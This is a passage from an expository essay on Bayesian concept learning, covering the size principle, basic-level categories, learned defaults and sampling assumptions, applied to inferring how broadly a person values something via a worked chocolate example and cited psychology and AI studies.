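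*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) tests the principle using similarity judgements. Two things that share a rare feature should seem more alike than two that share a common one, because the rare feature corresponds to a smaller kind. If the principle holds exactly, a feature's weight is inversely proportional to the number of things that have it. The paper estimates the weights from similarity ratings, compares them with the counts, and reports evidence for the predicted relationship. On the chocolate ladder, the principle predicts that being chocolate counts 200 times as much towards similarity as being pleasant.

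Tenenbaum's model fits people's answers less closely in a much larger data set on the number game, which Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published in 2016. As Padmanabhan and colleagues describe it, 606 people saw sets of one to four numbers, 255 sets in all, and judged whether the program would also produce various numbers from 1 to 100. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) compared the model with people's answers to 51 of these sets and found a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was 0.81 for a neural network that first learned to imitate the model and then trained on people's answers to other sets.

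One of the 51 sets was 66 and 78. The model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 because only 16 numbers in the range fit that rule, but people largely missed it or found it unconvincing. A small hypothesis can have a high likelihood without affecting the judgments of someone who never thinks of it.

Lake and colleagues also adjusted the Bayesian model to fit people's answers. Changing only the priors barely helped, giving a correlation of 0.67, but letting the likelihoods vary freely as well raised the correlation to 0.78. This suggests part of the problem is the assumption that every member of a kind is equally likely to come up, although the freer model had over half a million adjustable values and could have improved for other reasons.

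In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) removed parts of the model one at a time, as Tenenbaum had done. They measured the distance between each version's predictions and people's answers, from 0 (identical) to 1. The full model scored 0.36. Removing the size principle improved the score slightly, to 0.33, while removing hypothesis averaging worsened it to 0.60.

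Both studies support averaging, but only Tenenbaum's supports the size principle. The choice of examples may explain the disagreement. Tenenbaum's sets of four numbers either fitted an obvious rule or were close together, whereas Bigelow and Piantadosi drew theirs from 79 concepts, some as obscure as "one more than a power of two". Many of their sets also contained fewer than four numbers, and the size principle has less effect when there are fewer examples.

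Individual answers can be hard to interpret too. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares human and machine judgements, picks out the set 15, 39 and 35 from the same data. Only 18% of the 11 people who saw it thought that 41 was likely to come next, although 41 is odd, like all three examples. *CogGym* suggests that people were hedging between odd numbers and numbers in the teens and thirties. The size principle would favour the second group by about 16 to 1, because it has 20 members and the first has 50. But people could also have ignored size and found the narrower group more natural.

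None of this affects the derivation, because the likelihoods follow by arithmetic if the examples are random draws. It is unclear from the data how closely people follow the principle when they learn from each other.

### How many pleasures are there?

Everyone agrees that there are 50 even numbers up to 100 in the number game, but people don't agree on how many pleasures of eating chocolate there are. The ladder has five, one for each kind in the shop. A chocolate enthusiast might divide each kind into 20 varieties, by the origin of the beans, the filling and so on, and experience each differently.

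That makes 100 chocolate pleasures instead of 5. The broader levels include all the chocolates, so they also grow by 95, to 115, 195, 1,095 and 4,095. After three chocolates, with equal priors as before, the posteriors change as follows.

| Level | Five chocolate pleasures | A hundred chocolate pleasures |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate's pleasure | 98.4% | 56% |
| Pleasures of sweet food | 1.5% | 37% |
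| Pleasures of taste | 0.01% | 8% |
| Pleasure as such | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| All the goods in a life | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The probability that the person values a toffee rises from 1.6% to 44%, even though the person is the same and the learner has seen the same three chocolates. The order of the levels stays the same, because a level that includes another can never be smaller than it. But the learner is no longer nearly certain, because that near certainty depended on a decision about how to divide pleasures into separate ones.

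Counting experiences more finely doesn't change the posteriors if the learner divides every experience equally. If each experience on the ladder is split into 20, all the sizes grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. However, people tend to make more distinctions among things they know well, so a learner who relies on someone's own list of pleasures may count unevenly, with dozens of entries for chocolate and one for "music".

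Researchers on word learning have also had to decide how to measure a category's size. In an early version of their study, Xu and Tenenbaum had no access to the true number of dogs or vegetables in the world, so they used the average dissimilarity of the objects in a cluster. By this measure, one Dalmatian favoured "Dalmatians" over "dogs" by about 4 to 1, and three favoured it by about 65 to 1. Abbott and colleagues counted entries in WordNet, so the size of "dog" depended on how many breeds its editors had listed. Both models predicted people's choices well, so a good fit doesn't show which measure of size is right.

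Measuring a category's size by the dissimilarity of its members has an advantage for values, because 20 nearly identical truffles don't make chocolate any more varied. But the same problem then arises in the dissimilarity ratings, since a chocolate enthusiast may sincerely rate two truffles as being as different as a bath and a song.

The assumption of random draws gives a more principled way to count. The likelihood is the probability that someone with a given value would produce this example, so the learner should count experiences that are equally likely to come up, not the varieties the shop sells. If half of the sweet things the person eats are chocolate, each chocolate example favours chocolate's pleasure over the pleasures of sweet food by 2 to 1, and three favour it by 8 to 1.

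A learner could get that figure from a few weeks of shopping receipts. It is much harder to estimate what fraction of the pleasures in someone's life come from chocolate, and harder still to estimate the fraction for all the goods in a life. For example, it isn't clear whether a thirty-year friendship should count once or every day. The scores for neighbouring levels near the bottom of the ladder are therefore more trustworthy than those for the top.

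### Simpler descriptions

A learner could also prefer whichever level has the simplest description. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe a tradition in psychology that measures concepts by how simply they can be described. Roger Shepard and others, and later Jacob Feldman, sorted concepts by the logical form of their definitions and studied which forms people learn more easily.

Simplicity favours the broader levels of the chocolate ladder because they have fewer conditions, whereas the size principle favours the narrower ones. An experience only has to be pleasant to count as "pleasure as such". "Pleasures of taste" adds the condition that it comes from tasting something, "pleasures of sweet food" that the thing is sweet, and "chocolate's pleasure" that it is chocolate.

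Suppose that a preference for simplicity halves the prior for each extra condition. The posterior of chocolate's pleasure is then 57% instead of 77% after one chocolate, and 97% instead of 98.4% after three. The learner applies the preference once, through the prior, but applies the size principle with every example. With a stronger preference, the learner would need more chocolates to reach the same posterior, but enough chocolates would overcome any fixed preference that gives the narrow level a prior above 0.

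Measuring simplicity raises a problem similar to the counting problem, because the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. English has a word for chocolate, so "the pleasure of chocolate" is as short as "the pleasures of taste". In a language with no word for taste, a speaker might have to list the flavours, which would make the description of the broader level longer.

Still, some preference for simplicity is useful, because the size principle alone would always favour the set that contains only the examples. Tenenbaum mentions the hypothesis "all powers of two, except 32 or 4". It includes all four examples (16, 8, 2 and 64) and has five members, while "powers of two" has seven, so its likelihood is (7/5)⁴, or nearly 4, times as high. People don't take it seriously. Tenenbaum describes the rules they prefer as the most specific ones that are also reasonably simple.

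### No reward for going broader than necessary

When one level includes another and both fit the examples, the broader one can never have the higher likelihood. Further examples of the narrow kind widen the gap. The broader level can have the higher likelihood only if an example falls outside the narrower one, as the bath did.

Xu and Tenenbaum describe the size principle as a softer, statistical version of the subset principle, a rule from theories of how children learn grammar. Under the subset principle, the learner chooses the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples, because positive examples never rule out one that is too broad. The size principle favours the same level but leaves some probability on the others, so a learner who has seen a single chocolate can still consider a level that includes toffee.

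This caution can mislead the learner when the person values something broad and the examples happen to be narrow. If the person values pleasure as such, the learner will favour that level over chocolate's pleasure only if its prior is high enough. With the original sizes, a single chocolate favours chocolate's pleasure by 200 to 1, so the prior for pleasure as such would have to be more than 200 times as high. After three chocolates, it would have to be more than 8 million times as high.

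## Setting the prior: basic-level categories and other defaults

So far the learner has usually given every level the same prior. This assumes that people hold values at the broadest level as often as at the narrowest. A learner could instead start with a default, a level it considers more probable than the others before seeing any examples. Adults seem to have one for nouns. If they hear a new word for a single Dalmatian, they usually guess that it means dogs, rather than only Dalmatians or all animals.

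### The basic level

The same object can be a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, but most people call it a chair. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues named this middle level the basic level in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976). Broader categories such as furniture are superordinate, and narrower ones such as kitchen chairs are subordinate.

Rosch and colleagues argued that the basic level reflects how features cluster in the world. Creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur, so someone who knows that an animal is a bird can predict a lot about it. Narrow categories allow the most predictions, but they force people to notice differences that don't matter for the task at hand. The basic level is a compromise, the broadest level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common.

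The first four experiments looked for that level in nine taxonomies, including tools, furniture, clothing and birds. In one, 200 students wrote down the attributes of objects named at the three levels. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Another recorded the movements people make when they use an object, such as sitting on a chair. A third measured how much outline drawings of objects overlapped, and the fourth tested whether people could recognise an average of several outlines.

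The four measures gave the same result. Basic-level categories were the broadest ones whose members shared many attributes, called for similar movements, had similar shapes and were recognisable from an averaged shape. Eight further experiments found, among other things, that people first recognise an object at the basic level and that children sort and name things at that level before any other.

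### Category utility

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level with cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. They summed this over a category's features and expected the total to be highest at the basic level. However, a winged creature is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird, because every bird is an animal, so a true probability would always favour the broadest category. Rosch and colleagues noted in a footnote that their total was not a probability, but this makes it less clear how to calculate the total.

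The opposite measure, the probability of a feature given the category, has the opposite fault of tending to favour the narrowest category. A robin, for example, is more likely to be able to fly than a bird in general.

Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, proposed a measure that can peak in the middle. The category utility of a category is how much better someone can guess a thing's features if they find out whenever it belongs to that category:

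CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

Here P(c) is the proportion of things in category c, P(f) is the proportion of all things that have feature f, and P(f | c) is the proportion of things in c that have f. The sum is over the features.

The squares come from assuming that people guess a feature about as often as it occurs. Corter and Gluck use the example of newspapers, 60% of which have a picture on the cover. Someone who knows this will guess "picture" about 60% of the time, and so will guess it correctly 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Among tabloids, 90% have a picture, and the same calculation gives 81%. That is an improvement of 0.45, but only a third of newspapers are tabloids, so the category utility is 0.33 × 0.45, or about 0.15. All newspapers use black ink, so knowing that one is a tabloid doesn't help anyone guess the ink, and that feature adds nothing.

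Very broad categories score badly because their members vary too much to predict, and very narrow ones do because they rarely apply. Someone who learns that an object is a kitchen chair can predict only slightly more about it than someone who learns it is a chair, and far fewer objects are kitchen chairs.

Corter and Gluck report that category utility picks out the basic level in data on several natural hierarchies and on artificial ones. The artificial hierarchies matter because basic-level words in English also tend to be short, common and learned early, any of which might explain why people prefer them. Experimenters can remove those advantages from invented categories, and people still learn or name the middle level fastest if its features are arranged in the right way.

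### Experts have a lower default

The basic level is not the same for everyone. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) compared how people categorised things in a domain they knew well and in one they didn't. In the familiar domain, people used subordinate names as often as basic-level names, recognised subordinate categories just as quickly, and found them as distinct from one another as the basic-level ones.

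A default that suits most people may therefore be too broad for an expert. A chocolatier might say "praline" where most customers say "chocolate", so a learner should treat her word as weaker evidence that she means pralines in particular than if a customer had said it. Her expertise also doesn't show that her values are narrow, since she may be able to tell forty truffles apart and love them all for the same pleasure she finds in cheese.

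### Learning a word from one example or three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested how a default combines with examples. They showed 22 students photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles and asked them to help a puppet who spoke a different language. The students saw one or three objects with a new name, such as "fep", and then picked out the other feps from 24 more photographs.

The single objects were a Dalmatian, a green pepper and a yellow truck. The trials with three objects added two more to one of these, which determined how broad a category the examples covered. For example, the Dalmatian appeared with two other Dalmatians, with a terrier and a mutt, or with a toucan and a pig. The 24 test photographs always included two further Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals, along with similar sets of vegetables and vehicles.

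Xu and Tenenbaum also tested children aged three and four, with toys instead of photographs. At first the children picked freely from all 24 toys. They chose only 31% of the toys that matched a single example at the basic level, perhaps because some of them were reluctant to pick more than a few toys. In a second version, with 36 children, the experimenter instead held up ten toys one at a time and asked whether each was a fep. The table gives the adults' results and those from this second version, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles but labelled with the dog examples. (The children saw terriers instead of Dalmatians.)

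| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

After one example, adults extended the word to most other dogs but to few other animals, which is the pattern a basic-level default would produce. The children's answers fell off more gradually, so they show less sign of a default.

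Three Dalmatians made both adults and children much more cautious about extending the word to other dogs, as the size principle predicts, though later researchers have disputed how reliably this happens. Three different kinds of dog had the opposite effect, raising the rate at which adults extended the word to other dogs from 76% to 91%, and the children's rate from 40% to 75%. After the first Dalmatian, they must still have thought that the word might mean only Dalmatians. If they had simply assumed that a new word names a basic-level category, they would have settled on "dogs" after one example, and two more dogs would have taught them nothing.

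The second version for children also controlled for repetition. The experimenter named the single toy three times, so the children who saw it heard "fep" as often as those who saw three toys. Only the children who saw three different terriers became reluctant to extend the word to other dogs. If someone praises the same truffle three times, the learner should likewise count that as one example of what the person values.

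### A separate preference for the basic level

To explain these results, Xu and Tenenbaum used the tree of clusters they had built from the adults' similarity ratings. They gave a cluster a higher prior if it was distinctive, meaning that its members were much more similar to one another than to the members of the next larger cluster. The cluster of dogs scored 0.131 for distinctiveness, while a slightly narrower cluster, roughly dogs with a lot of white on them, scored 0.023. Without this difference in priors, the size principle would slightly favour the narrower cluster whenever it contained all the examples.

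A preference for distinctive clusters isn't the same as a preference for the basic level, because the most distinctive categories in this tree were superordinate ones, such as animals and vehicles. So Xu and Tenenbaum also tried a version of the model that multiplied the priors of "dog", "pepper" and "truck" by 10, a number they chose because it fitted the data best.

For adults, the extra preference raised the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers from 0.89 to 0.99. Without it, the model underestimated how often people would extend a word from one Dalmatian to other dogs, and overestimated how often they would extend it from three kinds of dog to other animals. For children, the correlation was 0.91 without the preference and 0.89 with it. Each correlation is based on only 12 averages (four sets of examples at three levels), so the small difference for children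 means little. The adults' results are better evidence because the preference also corrected specific errors in the model's predictions.

Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults acquire the preference by noticing how people use words. English has more subordinate names than basic-level ones; "dog" alone covers dozens of named breeds. But adults nearly always call a dog a "dog", so a learner who expects a new word to be a basic-level name will usually be right. The prior therefore depends on how often speakers use names at each level, not how many names exist. For values, it would depend on how often people hold a value at each level.

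### A default on the chocolate ladder

Suppose a learner thinks the pleasures of taste are 50 times as likely as each of the other four levels to be what someone values. The 50 is invented, like the sizes. The prior for the pleasures of taste is then 50/54, or about 93%.

After one chocolate, the learner multiplies each weight by the likelihood. The pleasures of taste score 50 × 1/100 = 0.5, chocolate's pleasure scores 1/5 = 0.2, and the five scores add up to 0.75125. The posterior for the pleasures of taste is therefore 0.5/0.75125, or about 67%.

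| Level | Equal priors, one chocolate | Taste default, one | Taste default, two | Taste default, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate's pleasure | 77% | 27% | 84% | 98% |
| Pleasures of sweet food | 19% | 7% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Pleasures of taste | 4% | 67% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Pleasure as such | 0.4% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| All the goods in a life | 0.1% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

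With this default, after one chocolate the learner estimates about a 67% chance that the person values a piece of cheese, compared with 4% under equal priors. After three chocolates, the chance falls below 1%. The adults who saw Dalmatians shifted in the same direction, although they still extended the word to 16% of the other dogs.

The default does little lasting damage if it is wrong. If the person values only chocolate, the learner will overestimate how much they value cheese, but a second chocolate example corrects most of the error. If the person values the pleasures of taste in general, the default keeps the learner from underestimating the value before it sees a savoury example. However, the learner will abandon a correct default just as quickly if the first three examples happen to be chocolates.

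The same prior weight has less effect on a broader level. If the learner gives pleasure as such 50 times the prior probability of each other level, then after one chocolate the posterior for pleasure as such is only 16%, compared with 64% for chocolate's pleasure. A weight of 200 would make the two equally probable.

### Do values have a basic level?

A learner would have more reason to use a default if values had a basic level, as objects do. There is little direct evidence that they do. Rosch and colleagues studied concrete objects, and left out food because it cuts across many other taxonomies. Xu and Tenenbaum used animals, vegetables and vehicles. Neither study shows whether people hold values mostly at the level of chocolate, taste or pleasure.

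Most of Rosch's tests would also be hard to run on values. People can't trace the outline of a pleasure, and there is no standard movement for valuing something. Tversky and Hemenway connected the basic level with the parts of objects, such as the legs and seat of a chair, but "pleasures of taste" doesn't have parts like these. The attribute test is more promising. Researchers could ask one group to list what the pleasures of chocolate have in common, a second group what the pleasures of taste have in common, and a third what all pleasures have in common. If the list became much shorter between one level and the next more general one, the more specific of the two would be a candidate for the basic level.

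The default could also come from how people talk about what they like. People often say "I love chocolate", and less often "I love the pleasures of taste" or "I love pleasure". If naming set the default, it would probably be the pleasure of chocolate, which the size principle favours anyway. With a prior weight of 50 on that level, one example of chocolate would raise its probability to 99.4%.

But the way someone names a value is weak evidence of its level. People choose words that suit the conversation, and someone choosing a dessert has no reason to mention concerts. A preference for the basic level helps people learn nouns because other speakers use nouns that way, and their usage determines what a noun means, but it doesn't determine what one person cares about. Someone may call their pet "the dog", like everyone else, and love only that dog.

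#### Category utility on the ladder

A learner could try to calculate a basic level for values from category utility. Suppose that all 4,000 goods in a life are equally likely to come up, and that the learner records four features of each: whether it involves chocolate, is sweet, is something the person tastes, and is pleasant. The category utilities are as follows.

| Level | Category utility |
|---|---|
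| Chocolate's pleasure | 0.005 |
| Pleasures of sweet food | 0.015 |
| Pleasures of taste | 0.05 |
| Pleasure as such | 0.24 |
| All the goods in a life | 0 |

The category "pleasure as such" has the highest score. It covers a quarter of all the goods, so it comes up often, and when it does, the learner can be sure that the good is pleasant. The category "all the goods in a life" scores 0 because everything on the ladder belongs to it, so learning that something belongs to it doesn't help the learner guess its features.

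The result depends heavily on which features the learner records. Suppose it adds nine features that every pleasure of taste has and no other good has, such as involving the tongue or being hard to enjoy on a full stomach. The pleasures of taste then score about 0.27 and pleasure as such about 0.26, so the basic level moves down a step. With only eight of these features, pleasure as such would still score higher, and a default that can change with one extra feature would be hard to defend.

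Category utility measures how well a category helps people to predict features. Even with an agreed list, a category can be very useful for prediction without being what anyone values. Knowing that a box of chocolates is expensive helps people to predict other features, such as the wrapping and the kind of shop that sells it, but the person may not care about the price at all.

### Basic-level names in vision-language models

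An AI system that learns from human writing and pictures might pick up people's defaults. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested this with two fairly small open models that take images and text as input, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D. They showed each model 28,250 photographs, 50 from each of 565 categories, and asked it to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They checked whether each description contained the basic-level name.

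Llama used the basic-level name for 60% of the photographs and Molmo for 52%. Sawyer and colleagues take anything above 50% as a sign of a human-like preference, but they chose that threshold themselves, and Molmo only just passes it. Matching words is also a rough method, because a subordinate name like "sports car" contains "car" and can count as basic-level, while a synonym for the basic-level name would count as a miss.

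Sawyer and colleagues also tested the effect of expertise. They told the models to name the kind of expert who would know about the object, claim to be one and then describe it. The share of basic-level names fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. Human experts also use basic-level names less often than novices do. But each answer was limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models used some of them to announce their expertise, which may explain part of the drop.

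The way these models name photographs doesn't show that they expect values to be at a middle level. The collection left out abstract categories, and Sawyer and colleagues give "romance" as an example of one that would be hard to interpret. A model could call a pictured truffle "chocolate" regardless of whether it would treat the person's value as covering chocolate, taste or every kind of pleasure.

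Models may also divide up the narrow levels differently from people. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or pasta, and gave several language and vision-language models the same task. Overall, the models' answers matched people's poorly. On average, about a third of the types the models listed did not appear in a large collection of Italian text, and some seem to have been invented by analogy, such as a "red California fir". The models did best on food, where 85% of their answers appeared in the collection, so chocolate may be an unusually easy case. A learner that took its list of narrow levels from such a model could assign prior probability to kinds that don't exist.

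### Learning a default from earlier values

If general facts about naming can't supply a default for values, the learner could get one from values whose level it already knows, most simply by counting how many fall at each level. Suppose it has learned, by asking or from varied examples, the level at which each of 49 people values chocolate, and all 49 value the pleasures of taste. If it adds one to every count, as Gagliardi and colleagues did for nouns and adjectives, the pleasures of taste have a count of 50 and each other level has a count of 1, which gives the 50-to-1 default in the example above. Real people would disagree more, so the default would be weaker.

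A learner can also notice patterns that carry over from one kind of value to another. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called such a general expectation an overhypothesis, a learned belief about what new hypotheses will be like, such as how broad they tend to be. The usual illustration is bags of marbles. If every bag so far has held marbles of a single colour, some all black and others all white, then one white marble from a new bag is enough to suggest that the rest are white. If every bag has held a mix of colours, one marble is weak evidence about the rest.

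*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum, 2007) describes how a learner can acquire such expectations by Bayesian inference. The learner simultaneously estimates what is in each bag and how bags tend to vary. The paper applies the same method to word learning, where children come to expect nouns for objects to group things by shape. Other researchers have since tested what people learn to expect about rules.

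For values, each person can be a bag and each of their values a marble, with the value's level of abstraction as the marble's colour. Suppose the learner starts with two equally probable overhypotheses. Either each person holds all their values at a single level, or the level varies at random from one value to the next. All five levels are equally probable in both cases. The learner knows two values for each of three people, say one about food and one about music, and each person's two values are at the same level. Such a match is certain if people are consistent and has a probability of 1/5 if the level is random, so three matches favour consistency by 5³, or 125 to 1.

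The learner then meets a fourth person, whose value for music is at the third step. It gives a probability of about 99% to their value for chocolate also being at the third step, the pleasures of taste. After one example of a chocolate, the posterior for this level is still about 96%. So six known values from three other people, and one from this person, have produced a stronger default than the 49 chocolate lovers did. Three chocolates would still overturn it, reducing the posterior to about 7%.

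That speed comes from considering only two extreme overhypotheses. One person with a broad value for music and a narrow one for food would refute perfect consistency, leaving only the overhypothesis of random steps. A more realistic learner would allow for degrees of consistency, as Kemp and colleagues' model does, and would need to observe more people to reach the same confidence.

The learner also has to decide which steps on different ladders correspond. "The pleasures of taste" is the third step for chocolate, but the third step from a favourite song could be the singer's other songs, the whole genre or music in general, depending on how many steps the learner puts in between. Matching levels by size instead would bring back the problem of how to count pleasures.

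People may also be inconsistent in how broad their values are. Someone can enjoy almost any kind of music but care about only one football team. If most people are like this, the learner will do better with a separate default for each kind of value, even though it will need many more known values to set those defaults.

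## Checking how the examples were chosen

The size principle assumes that the three chocolates are random draws from everything the person values. On that assumption, they favour chocolate's pleasure over pleasure in general by 8 million to 1. But suppose the learner finds out that the person ate all three at a chocolate tasting where nothing else was on offer. Someone who valued every kind of pleasure would have eaten chocolates there too, so the three chocolates are no evidence about the right level of abstraction.

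The learner therefore needs to know both what the examples were and how they came about. Psychologists call an assumption about how they came about a sampling assumption, and it affects the posterior through the likelihood.

### Strong and weak sampling

Under strong sampling, each example is a random draw from the true kind. If the kind has s members, each has a probability of 1/s, which leads to the size principle. Under weak sampling, the example is chosen for reasons unrelated to the value, and the learner then finds out whether the person values it. *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) gives the likelihood for both cases. Weak sampling gives the same likelihood to every level that includes the example and 0 to every level that doesn't. A weakly sampled example can therefore rule out a level, but it can't change the relative probabilities of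 the levels that remain.

The tasting is a case of weak sampling. The shop sells five chocolates, so each had a one-in-five chance of coming next, whether or not the person also values cheese, baths and friendship. The three chocolates have a likelihood of (1/5)³ under all five levels, so equal priors stay at 20% each. Similarly, if a scientist chooses which temperatures to test a bacterium at, the lack of results at other temperatures doesn't suggest that it would die there.

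The learner often won't know whether there was a tasting. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance of a tasting where only chocolate was on offer, and that otherwise the examples are random draws from the true kind. If the person values only chocolate's pleasure, the probability of the three chocolates is (1/5)³ either way. If the person values pleasure as such, the probability is at least 0.01 × (1/5)³, because there may have been a tasting. The chocolates can therefore favour the narrow level by at most 100 to 1, and a hundred more from the same occasion wouldn't raise that limit. If the chance of a tasting is 50%, the limit is 2 to 1.

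This calculation assumes that people are equally likely to be at the tasting however narrow or broad their value is. If the person walked past a cheesemonger and a record shop to get there, their choice of shop is some evidence for a narrow value. But they made that choice once, so the learner should count it as one example, not three.

### Examples from a helpful teacher

The person might also choose examples in order to explain what they value. Such examples are neither random draws nor unrelated to the value. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths proposed a model of this kind of teaching in 2014. The teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and the learner takes that preference into account. The likelihood of a set of examples d is

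P(d | h) = P(h | d)^α / Σ P(h | d′)^α

where P(h | d) is the probability the learner would give the true hypothesis after seeing d, and the sum runs over all the sets the teacher could show. The larger α is, the more reliably the teacher picks the most helpful set. The definition is circular, because the learner's posterior depends on what the teacher would do, and the reverse. One way to solve it is to start with a simple learner and repeat the calculation until the answer settles.

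Suppose there are only two levels, the pleasure of chocolate and pleasure as such, with equal priors, and α is 1. The person can show either three chocolates, or a chocolate, a bath and a song. They have to show the three chocolates if they value only the pleasure of chocolate, but they can show either set if they value pleasure as such.

The simplest learner only rules levels out. After three chocolates, this learner would give pleasure as such a probability of 1/2, and after the mixed set it would be certain. A teacher who values pleasure as such therefore shows the three chocolates with probability

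(1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3

After seeing three chocolates, a learner who expects this assigns a probability of only 1/4 to the teacher meaning pleasure as such. A teacher who does mean pleasure as such would then show that learner three chocolates with probability 1/5. Further rounds of this reasoning lower the teacher's probability to 1/7, then 1/9, and so on towards 0. In the limit, the learner concludes that a helpful teacher who shows three chocolates means the pleasure of chocolate.

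The size principle gives the same answer, but this calculation depends on which other examples the teacher could have shown, not on a count of pleasures. A teacher who had only a box of chocolates to hand couldn't have shown the bath, so the two levels would have equal likelihoods again. A teacher who had never considered whether baths matter to them in the same way wouldn't think to include one either.

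### When only some examples are informative

Many examples fall between strong and weak sampling. Navarro and colleagues describe someone in Australia learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all with about 4.5% alcohol. If these were independent draws from all the world's beers, they would be strong evidence that beer always has between 4% and 5% alcohol. But the second Victoria Bitter is a repeat, two of the three brands are lagers, and the same bars often serve all three. A cautious drinker might count the four beers as only one or two independent draws, and wouldn't be very surprised by a Belgian beer with 8.5%.

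In their mixed model, each example comes from the true kind with probability t. Otherwise it could be anything in the whole domain, and it conveys nothing about the level. For a level with s members in a domain of N things, the likelihood of one example is

P(x | h) = t × 1/s + (1 − t) × 1/N if x falls under h, and 0 if it doesn't.

A t of 1 gives strong sampling and a t of 0 gives weak sampling. The domain of the chocolate ladder is the 4,000 goods in a life. If t is 0.1, the likelihood of a chocolate is 0.1/5 + 0.9/4,000 = 0.020225 under chocolate's pleasure and 0.1/1,000 + 0.9/4,000 = 0.000325 under pleasure as such. One chocolate favours the narrow level by about 62 to 1, and three favour it by about 240,000 to 1. The table gives the posteriors after three chocolates, starting from equal priors.

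| Level | t = 1 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.001 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate's pleasure | 98.4% | 98.3% | 55% | 20% |
| Pleasures of sweet food | 1.5% | 1.7% | 16% | 20% |
| Pleasures of taste | 0.01% | 0.02% | 11% | 20% |
| Pleasure as such | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 9% | 20% |
| All the goods in a life | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 9% | 20% |
| *Chocolate's pleasure against pleasure as such* | *8 million to 1* | *240,000 to 1* | *6 to 1* | *1 to 1* |

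The posterior probability of chocolate's pleasure hardly changes even if nine in ten examples are uninformative, because the model treats an uninformative example as a random pick from the 4,000 goods. Three random picks would all be chocolates only about once in 500 million tries.

The earlier result depends mostly on that assumption, which fails in the chocolate shop because the uninformative examples are chocolates too. Suppose again that t is 0.1, but that the other nine in ten examples come from the shop's five chocolates. The likelihood of a chocolate is then 0.2 under chocolate's pleasure and 0.1/1,000 + 0.9/5 = 0.1801 under pleasure as such. Three chocolates now favour the narrow level by only 1.4 to 1, compared with 240,000 to 1 before. So the learner has to estimate both how many examples are uninformative and what those examples would be.

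Navarro and colleagues point out that as long as t is above 0, enough examples lead to the same conclusion as strong sampling. With t at 0.001 and the whole domain of 4,000 goods, 28 chocolates favour chocolate's pleasure over pleasure as such by more than 8 million to 1. But this result requires each example to have its own separate chance of being informative. If a single tasting could account for all of them, the limit on the odds remains, however many examples there are.

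### Whether people take sampling into account

In a second 2007 paper, *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning*, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether the way examples are chosen affects how people generalise. In one condition a knowledgeable teacher chose the examples of a new word, and in the other the learners chose examples themselves. Lewis and Frank (2018) report in *Still Suspicious* that people generalised more narrowly only when the teacher had chosen the examples, and cite their own 2016 replication in support.

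The same distinction applies when the learner offers the person things to try. Suppose it sees the person choose one chocolate, then offers two more, which the person also enjoys. The person chose only the first. If that choice was a random draw from what they value, the three chocolates favour the pleasure of chocolate over the pleasures of sweet food as the value by only 4 to 1, not the 64 to 1 that three random draws would give.

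Jenkins and colleagues object that Xu and Tenenbaum used a different likelihood function for each condition. The researcher chooses which function to run, so the model doesn't explain why children treat the two situations differently. The mixed model puts both cases into one formula, but someone still has to set t. The objection is a fair criticism of the model as psychology, but it matters less for a learner trying to find out what a person values, because the learner can set t using whatever information it has about the situation.

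Navarro and colleagues tried to estimate the t that people use when nobody tells them how the examples arose. They gave 22 students problems such as guessing the temperatures at which a bacterium can survive. The students saw a few temperatures at which it had survived, estimated the probability of survival at 24 others, and repeated their estimates as more results came in. If they assumed strong sampling, extra results within the same range should have made them more doubtful about temperatures outside it. Their estimates did fall, but by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

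The repeated rounds were necessary because a person's t can't be inferred from their first answers. Someone who expects broad categories and assumes strong sampling can give the same first answers as someone who has no such expectation and assumes weak sampling. Two students gave similar answers after three temperatures, but their answers diverged as they saw more. The best estimates of their t were 0.47 and 0.02. Across the group, some students seemed to assume pure strong sampling and others pure weak sampling, but most fell in between, often with a fairly low t.

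A second experiment, with 20 people, varied the story behind the examples. Participants imagined themselves as explorers learning about local foods. Eight read that a guide had given them the examples, and 12 read that they had collected the examples more or less at random. Estimates fell by about 3 points as examples accumulated, and the story made no difference to t. The groups were small, and Navarro and colleagues suspect that the story's hint was too subtle. By contrast, Xu and Tenenbaum's participants could see who was choosing the examples.

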